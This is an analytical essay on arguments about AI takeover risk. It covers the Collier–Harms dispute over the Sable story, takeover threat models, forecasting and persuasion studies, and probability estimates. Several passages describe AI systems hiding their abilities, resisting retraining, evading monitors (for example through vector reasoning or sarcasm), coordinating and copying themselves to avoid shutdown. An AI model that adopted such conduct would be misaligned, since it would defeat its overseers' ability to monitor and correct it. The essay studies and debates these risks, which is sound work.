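In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book never defends "fast takeoff," although its claim that extinction is nearly inevitable depends on it. She uses the term to mean a rapid, sharp rise in AI from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, objected that the idea gets two sentences in the book's introduction.

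The connection is the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at making a superintelligence safe. Collier thought this would follow if future AI were so different from present AI that studying present systems taught us nothing. But if AI improves steadily, even fairly fast, she argued, researchers can learn from their failures with weaker systems. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it had spent a good while there.

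In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, answered that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that its argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the story deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much and can't become vastly superintelligent until well after humanity has lost power. The story also contains no nanotechnology before that point. Harms compared its breakthrough, Galvanic's new scaling law, to real ones such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and said the argument doesn't depend on it either.

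Harms also denied that steady progress gives people more than one chance. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have only recently spotted. People's experience building spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. A weaker AI that tries to take over and fails might teach people something useful, but it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

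Clara Collier replied in the comments that she should have been more careful. In earlier drafts she had tried to separate an intelligence explosion from fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she then "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". The review now has "fast takeoff" in places where Harms's quotations from it have "an intelligence explosion".

Collier did not withdraw her main objection, that the story contains a discontinuity even though Yudkowsky and Soares believe it doesn't. She argued that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape, and can then carry out a plan to take over the world within months. Collier accepted that AI might kill everyone even if it improved gradually, but she rejected the book's claim that it certainly would.

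Collier also questioned the idea that an AI can take over the world once it passes some level of intelligence, since its success also depends on its opponents. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AI would outperform human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity alone. What happened in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded. The biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do the bioengineering in such stories without many slow experiments. Human-level AIs face the same obstacle, and so does Sable, because it does not start with the nearly magical science of Yudkowsky's older examples.

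### Where the jump is

Another commenter disputed Collier's reading of the story. The book says AI models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024, so Sable's wish to escape isn't new. Galvanic's engineers designed Sable to reason in vectors, whereas Collier had written that it invented this overnight. Galvanic combined three technical advances in Sable, and the commenter thought that about three comparable ones probably separated OpenAI's GPT-4 from GPT-5. The commenter described progress in the story as somewhat more abrupt than in the most likely future, but involving no magic.

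Collier conceded the detail about vectors. A third participant noted that her point still holds, because Sable does develop a new way of thinking during the night that makes it more capable and defeats the alarms. Collier also complained that the book calls AI's abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow" or "clever tricks". These descriptions imply that the safeguards are bound to fail, but they are not evidence of it.

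Collier's critic had a better argument than the adjectives, which was that companies have often been surprised when their safeguards failed. In 2022, for instance, they trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that many safeguards have worked, and that past failures justify great care but don't show that failure is certain.

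The clearest argument that the story contains a hidden discontinuity came from another LessWrong commenter, who looked at the opening scene. Sable can comfortably prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Galvanic's engineers are impressed when it proves some modest theorems. A company could be so wrong about its own model only if the model had improved very suddenly or if each generation of models had hidden more of its ability than the last.

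The commenter estimated that the proof cost about $3 million, assuming a price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. The whole night takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.4 million to $12.8 million at those prices. Either amount is tiny for an AI company, and a model that could do such work so cheaply should be useful for many other things. Slightly weaker models should also have been useful enough to change the world before Sable arrived, but in the story they have hardly done so.

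The same commenter objected to other details. Galvanic would normally have found a poor version of parallel scaling before a very good one, and would have measured how well it worked on a small scale. Galvanic does not seem to test Sable seriously before using it. No other AI does anything important, even though rivals would probably have similar systems. The commenter guessed that the story was in the most discontinuous 15% of plausible futures, and that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, was in the most discontinuous 35%. *AI 2027* is faster than the commenter expected but has fewer unexplained jumps.

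One reply was that smooth trends are made up of many small jumps. When companies find a new technique, they often at least double the computing power behind it, and occasionally the gain will be more than the safeguards can handle. The commenter roughly agreed, and said that a smoother scenario would not necessarily be safe but would be substantially less risky.

Harms is right that Yudkowsky and Soares left runaway self-improvement out of the opening scene. But Sable needs a large gap between what it can do and what Galvanic thinks it can do, and the story creates that gap in a single night. If a reader expects AI to improve in small steps, with each step tested, the scene seems to give them no reason to expect such a gap.

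Yudkowsky and Soares could have written a version without the jump. One of the alternative openings on the book's website has no breakthrough. AI gradually takes on more of the economy, and people patch each problem as it arises. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, AIs acting together become able to remove people from control. This version is close to Karnofsky's argument and would have addressed Collier's objection more directly, but it would also have needed Karnofsky's assumption that many AIs would cooperate.

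The alternative opening also explains why MIRI's supporters consider the dispute about jumps less important than Collier does. An AI's ability might rise smoothly while the consequences of a mistake change abruptly. In a LessWrong discussion of another MIRI essay, one defender of the view imagined raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade makes little difference, because at some point it becomes strong enough to burn the city down. Whatever its owners learned while it was small then has to work on the first attempt.

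A critic agreed that this moment would come but not that the owners would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. The defender replied that perhaps two dozen things would change between an AI too weak to take over and one strong enough. People might see twelve of the changes coming from earlier experience and think of another six in advance, which would leave six surprises. If each surprise has an independent chance *p* of defeating the safeguards, the chance that they survive all six is

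(1 − *p*)⁶

With *p* at 5%, the safeguards have about a 74% chance of holding. At 50%, they have less than a 2% chance. Gradual progress therefore still requires getting something right the first time, but that requirement alone does not make failure nearly certain. The chance of failure depends on *p*, which several years with near-human AIs might lower. The critic thought that three such years would make takeover about a third as likely, and objected to telling a sudden story when one believes a gradual one would end the same way. That would be like warning that an enemy will invade the east coast with no idea which coast it will choose.

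### The video version

In 2026, 80,000 Hours, whose podcast had interviewed Karnofsky, released a forty-minute video about the book on its channel AI in Context. The video retells the Sable story with a weaker and more familiar AI. AI in Context lists eight differences from the book and gives a reason for each:

| Sable in the book | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| Has long-term memory | Simplicity |
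| Thinks better on more machines | Simplicity; similarity to current AI |
| Reasons in vectors | Simplicity; similarity to current AI |
| Thinks more than a trillion vectors in a night | Similarity to current AI |
| Steers its next round of training, without fine-tuning itself | Simplicity; similarity to current AI |
| Develops new ways of thinking that get past the alarms | Simplicity; similarity to current AI |
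| Could prove the Riemann hypothesis but hides it | Simplicity; similarity to current AI |
| Makes use of smaller and specialised versions of itself | Simplicity |

The video's Sable is more like a scaled-up version of current language models. It reasons in tokens instead of vectors and runs as many separate copies. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology "might be sufficient" for a dangerous situation, which is a much more modest claim than the book's title. They say the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism.

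Giving the AI fewer abilities makes it more believable but makes some of its success harder to explain. The video's separate copies have to cooperate, which the book's copies did automatically because they shared a mind. Collier had already asked why all the copies of Sable would keep the same goals throughout the takeover, and that question matters more for the video.

People are also more likely to notice the plot if the AI reasons in tokens, because they can read what it writes to itself. A participant in the discussion with Collier thought that a similar story could work even for a model that thinks only in English. For example, if the model started to use sarcasm, a monitor that took it literally would miss the meaning. That is possible, but the monitor would still have a better chance with English than with lists of 16,384 numbers.

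One change in the video arguably makes the AI stronger. The book's Sable can only influence how Galvanic trains it, by choosing what to think about, whereas the video's Sable fine-tunes itself, directly adjusting the numbers that determine its behaviour. This brings the story closer to current AI, since fine-tuning is a familiar technique, but it also gives Sable a more direct way to improve itself.

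The video assumes a more ordinary design for the AI, but its makers still rely on evidence that AI can improve abruptly. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for the video, lists sources on how realistic the Sable story is. It cites an OpenAI post about AI progress under the heading of recursive self-improvement, and the results of OpenAI's o1 model on a reasoning test as an example of a single run that produced huge progress. The page also links to critics, including the founders of the company Mechanize.

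### What the Riemann proof changed

When the book came out in September 2025, Sable's hidden proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an easy way to show how far ahead of people the AI was, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859. About fourteen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

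The proof is correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the reasoning.

This makes one of the book's boldest assumptions look much less bold. Anyone who dismissed Sable in 2025 because they thought no AI would soon be able to help settle the Riemann hypothesis was wrong. It also weakens the suspicion that Yudkowsky and Soares had described a distant superintelligence and called it a modest AI, because, at least in mathematics, the ability they gave Sable arrived soon after they described it.

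It arrived differently, however. In August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but had produced a new partial result while trying. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, and two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, did so. Anyone following the subject could see a failed attempt that yielded a partial result and, three months later, a proof, whereas Sable's makers see only modest theorems.

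Other companies were close behind, or ahead on other problems. Williams notes that in September 2026 OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. In the story, Sable has no serious rival. What really happened fits the LessWrong commenter's expectation of several strong AIs and visible steps better than it fits the story, although public successes don't rule out that some AI is hiding other abilities.

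The proof is also weak evidence about whether Sable would win. An AI can test a proof in Lean entirely on a computer, much as AlphaZero could practise Go, but it would need a laboratory to test a virus. Proving a theorem doesn't test whether an AI could stay hidden, raise money or keep its copies loyal. Alpöge and Claude were also working together on a task that Alpöge and his employer wanted done.

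Suppose that in 2025 someone gave AI a 20% chance of soon being able to prove the hypothesis, and gave the rest of the Sable story a 10% chance if it could. The whole story then had a 2% chance. After the proof, the 20% becomes 100%, and the whole story rises to 10% if the estimate for the rest of it stays the same. The ability appeared openly and step by step, which is some reason to lower that estimate, because the rest of the story depends on a company that does not know what its AI can do. Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It is a good warning about how fast abilities can arrive, but much weaker evidence about what an AI with those abilities would do.

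### When people hand over the keys

Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (March 2025) considers a world that offers almost no challenge. Its central claim is that AIs will not need to seize power grids, banks or the internet, because people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". The essay belongs to a series in which writers speak for themselves, not for the institute.

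The writer still expects superintelligence, but the essay explicitly sets aside how an AI might escape over the internet and build an independent base, which is the subject of most takeover stories, including Sable's. It also sets aside where an AI's goals come from and how one generation of AI improves on the last, which leaves an argument mostly about people.

The story starts with the benefits of AI. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. People come to treat such gains as normal and build on them. They also tend to give the most important work to the best AI they can afford. The AI most capable of threatening humanity would probably be the most capable AI in general, so by the time it was dangerous it would already be running much of the economy.

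Competition discourages people from checking an AI's work. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting, while the other just follows the AI. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the careless firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn much more money. Cautious owners may keep control of their AIs, but less cautious ones will outcompete them.

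Then it becomes hard to stop using AI. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. If a hospital saved one hundred patients a week before it used AI and saves two hundred with it, switching the AI off would mean letting a hundred more people die each week. The writer therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning it is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen.

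Much of this would apply to human-level AIs. A trading program doesn't have to be superintelligent to be faster than a committee, and the hospital's dilemma depends on how useful the AI is. The essay strengthens a weak point in Karnofsky's argument, because AIs that already run factories and power stations would not need to build a base in secret. It does less to support his assumption that the AIs would act together, since AIs from many companies might share the work. The writer accepts that the market could stay divided among many AIs, but notes that each leading company is trying to build the single best system.

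The claim that people could not follow what the AI was doing does require superintelligence. The writer compares people to a dog at the vet, which could never imagine the antibiotics and microscopes involved. People could understand the plans of a human-level AI if they took the time. They might not, for the same reason as in the trading example, but a regulator could require every firm to do so, and then no firm would lose out by being careful.

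The forecast that nobody would switch the AI off is also less certain than the writer suggests. The writer criticises optimists for assuming that people will do something just because they can. But the Edison case shows only that people disliked a blackout held as a tribute, and the writer admits that a real threat is a stronger motive. In 2020 many governments closed schools, borders and large parts of their economies within weeks because of a new virus. They also disagreed about the threat, acted at different times and faced organised opposition, much as the writer predicts. An AI shutdown would probably go the same way, with some countries acting quickly and others not at all, and it would fail if the AI kept running in the countries that refused.

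## Whether the weaker argument persuades sceptics

Karnofsky left superintelligence out of his argument because he thought it drove people away. If he is right, the argument should work best on sceptics who take AI seriously but find the idea of superintelligence confused. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit this description. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades and with people in control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

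### Which of their reasons depend on superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is poorly defined and that nobody can rank species by it on a single scale. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they think modern people owe their power to tools and knowledge rather than to better brains.

"AI as Normal Technology" criticises the definitions used in arguments about AI risk and questions whether there will be a sudden moment of recursive self-improvement. Both objections lose their force against an argument that assumes only human-level AI, which Karnofsky defines by the work it can do. The paper also predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI only as persuasive as a skilled fraudster would be consistent with that prediction.

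However, their conclusion does not depend heavily on these doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they write that whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman is "irrelevant" to the worry about control. In their account, the worry has two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and more powerful AI escapes human control. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and hope to give powerful AI the right goals instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI from gaining power, however capable it becomes, so someone who assumes a less capable AI concedes a point they did not need.

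The weaker argument leaves most of the sceptics' reasons for confidence intact. One is that people are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and report that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis in hospital patients did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

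Slow adoption is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, because his AIs rely on people putting them to work. He told Wiblin that slow progress in AI's abilities would largely remove his worry. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is about slow adoption, but both kinds of slowness affect whether society has time to adjust. To persuade them, Karnofsky would have to show that change will be fast, and assuming less capable AI does not help with that. He could reply that an AI company can run hundreds of millions of copies on its own computers without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. But without wider adoption, those copies would have fewer robots and weapons to take over.

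Human control is the other main reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve everything an AI does, because the person would end up approving things without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They think control will be much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Leaving out superintelligence therefore strengthens their case, since it grants an assumption they would otherwise have to defend. Karnofsky would have to answer that the AIs assisting people would join the takeover, which is his least secure assumption.

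Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI that escapes and copies itself, but they treat it as a problem of misalignment, which they call by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They expect an AI with dangerous goals to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI could pretend to be well behaved, but they see deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings. Karnofsky doesn't answer any of this in his 2022 post because he deliberately set aside whether AIs would want to attack.

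Someone making the weaker argument would be more persuasive about military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude from *AI as Normal Technology* and say needs a deeper analysis. The most plausible way for human-level AIs to take over is to seize weapons that people have already built and automated, as Shulman suggested. A sceptic could agree with the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case and still worry about that.

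Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their work surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone nudged towards their view by the disappointment might not have understood it. Their view does not depend on AI being weak, so a takeover argument that assumes weaker AI is unlikely to change their minds.

### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

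The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues mainly from strong assumptions. The project says it disagrees with them most in expecting AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting models would be so capable that any estimate of what AI can't do would be worthless.

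The AI Futures Project's answer about adoption does not depend on the loop. The group thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace, even if hospitals are cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people did not wait for their employers to buy anything. This is a good reply to the sepsis tool example, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has handed over very little power. The group also objects to the exclusion of military AI, and notes that the US Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies.

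The reply's argument about human control does depend on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops most criminals but would not stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, or, by analogy, a hostile superintelligence. But the project agrees that such measures suit the early period, when AI is "close-to-human-level and remains controllable". It adds that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited and as lacking in its own goals as the project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

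This concession is awkward for anyone who argues from human-level AI, since it comes from people who think a catastrophe may be only years away. They may have been picturing a few closely watched systems, which would be easier to control than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. Near the end, the AI Futures Project writes that even if superintelligence is impossible, people will face "beings as capable as the brightest humans" that work many times faster and can be mass-produced. This is Karnofsky's scenario with faster AI, but the AI Futures Project gives it only one sentence and doesn't explain how these beings would get past the controls. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response by another critic, also stresses the changes that superintelligent AI may bring.

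It would be unfair to say that Karnofsky's tactic failed to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best-known reply to them barely used it. The two sides also agree on a good deal without it. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, who support many of the same policies, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protection.

### Two months of argument

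In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test of whether argument changes minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the project, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports it in full. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

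The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not the reason they had changed their forecasts.

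The sceptics did not think AI would stay weak. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. Suppose that only AI of this kind could cause the catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe once it exists is then

sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

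Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is so large that the exact method hardly matters. Both groups thought AI at least as capable as the AI Karnofsky describes would probably arrive, but they disagreed greatly about what would happen next.

This result can be read in Karnofsky's favour. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups disagreed about when AI would be far beyond people in every relevant area. If the sceptics saw little danger before that point, an argument that human-level AIs could already win addresses their doubt directly. But the groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop lethal goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Assuming less capable AI doesn't settle the first of these, and it makes the sceptics' position on the other two more reasonable.

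The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This could make the weaker argument less persuasive to them, because it replaces one large assumption with several smaller ones. There have to be many AIs, and they have to coordinate, keep their plan secret, get weapons and win. If someone gives each of these five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the whole plan has a 17% chance. At 30% each, it has a 0.24% chance, which is close to the sceptics' own figure.

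The sceptics put more weight on demonstrations. One of the best questions the participants identified for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An AI could do both without being a superintelligence. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups of participants.

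The two groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome and the concerned group gave 40%. A writer trying to persuade sceptics like these might do better to weaken claims about how soon and how completely AI will harm humanity than claims about what AI can do.

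### Experiments with readings and talks

The other studies tested readings or talks. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked about 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from the authors of papers at three major conferences, to rate eight introductions to AI safety. All of them read or watched the same eight in a set order. They scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. From most to least preferred, the introductions were:

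1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*
3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*
4. John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment*
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*
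8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*

The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. They often complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. This fits Karnofsky's belief that exotic ideas put people off, but Gates and Burns measured approval and did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. One reader of the study pointed out that Steinhardt never explicitly claims that AI might threaten humanity's existence. A researcher could enjoy his posts and carry on working as before. Another reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, since the ratings might partly reflect how respected each author was in the field.

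Readers also disagreed about whether to choose arguments this way. One recommended starting with the least controversial points, so that people might reach the rest by themselves. Another found this alarming, because the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. The first replied that they would be happy for people on the other side to use the method on them.

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI, including the alignment problem and the incentives that might lead an AI to seek power. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*. That is high for a single conversation, but it is self-reported, there was no comparison group, and the effect was not necessarily an increase in concern.

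Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of those interviews to identify the most common objections to worrying about AI. Field turned these into nine statements and surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. None of the statements is that AI can't surpass people. About 42% agreed with the closest one, that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to worry about. Other common objections would apply to AI of any ability: 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn off AIs that behaved badly. An argument that assumes weaker AI gives readers who hold these views little reason to change them.

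Field then randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: Russell's essay, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic near-future forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. The 87 experts who got past this stage became very slightly more concerned, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Only about 22 people read each one, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The readings also differed in author, tone, length and subject, so even if one had clearly persuaded more people, the study would not have shown which of these mattered. Field gave every participant the same definition of advanced AI, so the study did not test whether a weaker definition would change their answers.

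Random assignment makes Field's study more reliable than a later one that found larger changes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made the case from superintelligence for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded:

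| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because the ranges are wide and most people stayed in the same one. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, one of them was the speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

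Even with those weaknesses, the survey suggests that talk of superintelligence doesn't put everyone off. Newcomers shifted their views the most, and they had just heard the strong version of the argument. But they had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and they started at around 50%, while the median was 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. Karnofsky wanted to reach people who had heard about superintelligence and dismissed it, and few of them were likely to attend a talk by Soares.

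### A test of the assumption itself

None of these studies varied only the AI's assumed capability. The commenter who told fewer than ten people a story without nanotechnology came closer, but that story changed the technology the AI used rather than its intelligence.

A proper experiment would randomly assign readers to three groups. Two groups would read different versions of the same takeover story, one with AIs as capable as skilled people and the other with superintelligent AIs. The third group would read something unrelated. Both versions of the story should have the same number of AIs, motive, familiar weapons and ending, and be equally long and well written.

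Before reading, participants would say what they doubted: that AI could far surpass people, that it would seek power, or that people would fail to control it. Karnofsky's tactic should work best on those who doubt only the first. Afterwards, they would estimate the chance that the AIs in the story could win if they tried, and separately the chance of a real takeover this century. If the weaker version raised only the first estimate, readers would have accepted the argument without becoming more worried. Researchers could ask again six months later to see whether any change had lasted.

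The experiment would have to be much larger than Field's. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5, they need about 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all. Taking account of each person's earlier answers would reduce this. At Field's response rate, 1,200 experts would mean about 12,000 invitations, so it would be easier to begin with members of the public who doubt that superintelligence is possible.

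## Conservative lower bound or motte-and-bailey

An argument can persuade people without supporting what they come to believe. Defenders of the weak-assumption argument often treat it as a lower bound on the danger from AI in general. That reasoning holds only under three conditions:

- The weaker AIs have a real chance of winning. A lower bound close to zero may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to worry.
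- Greater ability does not reduce that chance. Otherwise the more capable AIs that people go on to build might be less dangerous.
- The other premises do not become harder to satisfy as ability falls.

The last condition matters because the chance of a takeover is a product, in which each term assumes that the ones before it came true:

chance of takeover = chance that the AIs exist × chance that they try × chance that they act together × chance that they win

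Weaker AIs are more likely to exist than stronger ones. But they are less likely to succeed in taking over, and perhaps less likely to try or to act together, so the overall probability of takeover can be lower. Arguing from weak capabilities may therefore require much stronger assumptions about other factors, such as whether the AIs would try to take over and whether they would coordinate.

Whether the weaker AIs could win is still in dispute, mainly because the answer depends on how many weapons and factories people automate first. The condition that greater ability wouldn't hurt an AI's chances is more likely to hold, since a more capable AI could still do whatever a weaker one could. But this assumes that both would face the same defences. People might guard a superintelligence more closely than an office assistant, or use more capable AIs to protect themselves.

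This condition also assumes that AIs can be ranked from weaker to stronger. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that scores can put models in rough order but can't show how much better one model is than another, because no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A lower bound needs only the order. But the AIs of 2026 are better than people at mathematics and worse at judgement, so they are neither weaker nor stronger than a human-level AI.

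### An example with made-up numbers

The numbers below are purely illustrative. Both routes to takeover assume AIs that want control.

| | Strong route: one superintelligence | Weak route: many human-level AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI exists | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the AIs act together | Not needed | 0.3 |
| Chance that they win | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Result | 0.285 | 0.096 |

The weak route starts from a much safer assumption about capability, yet its estimate of takeover risk is only about a third as large as the superintelligence route's. Most of the difference comes from coordination. Many human-level AIs have to agree on a plan and keep to it, whereas a single superintelligence does not (although any copies it made would have to stay loyal). With the other numbers unchanged, the two estimates would be equal only if the human-level AIs had an 89% chance of acting together.

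For a sceptic who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of ever existing, the strong route falls to 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.01. The weak route stays at 0.096 because it does not depend on superintelligence, and it remains the larger danger as long as coordination has more than a 3% chance. The best case for Karnofsky's tactic is that it can offer this sceptic a reason for concern that the standard argument does not provide.

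It would be a mistake to add the two results together. Most futures that contain a superintelligence also contain human-level AIs at some earlier point, so the sum would count many of them twice. Suppose the 0.8 includes the 0.3, which leaves a 0.5 chance that AI reaches human level and stops there. The total is then roughly

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.345

For the sceptic, the same sum gives about 0.104. The weak route's 0.096 is below both totals, so in this example it is a true lower bound. But it depends heavily on the probability assigned to coordination. Someone who gives coordination a 1% chance gets about 0.003 from the weak route, and few people would change their plans over a lower bound that small.

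The example generously assumes that the AIs try. An AI deciding whether to join a plot has to consider the chance that the others will not. On these numbers, the chance that the AIs act together and win is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. In the earlier example of an AI weighing an attack against continued cooperation, attacking was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 30%. The superintelligence, with a 95% chance, would attack, while a human-level AI with the same values would keep cooperating. So as ability falls, the premise that the AIs try becomes harder to satisfy, as does the premise that they coordinate.

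### Lowering the bar for powerful AI

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three then look for ways in which humanity might survive, and find four main ones:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
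- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy people.
- Such AIs would destroy people, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They consider the 90% estimate unreasonably confident. They also think that looking for ways to survive puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, much as Karnofsky wanted.

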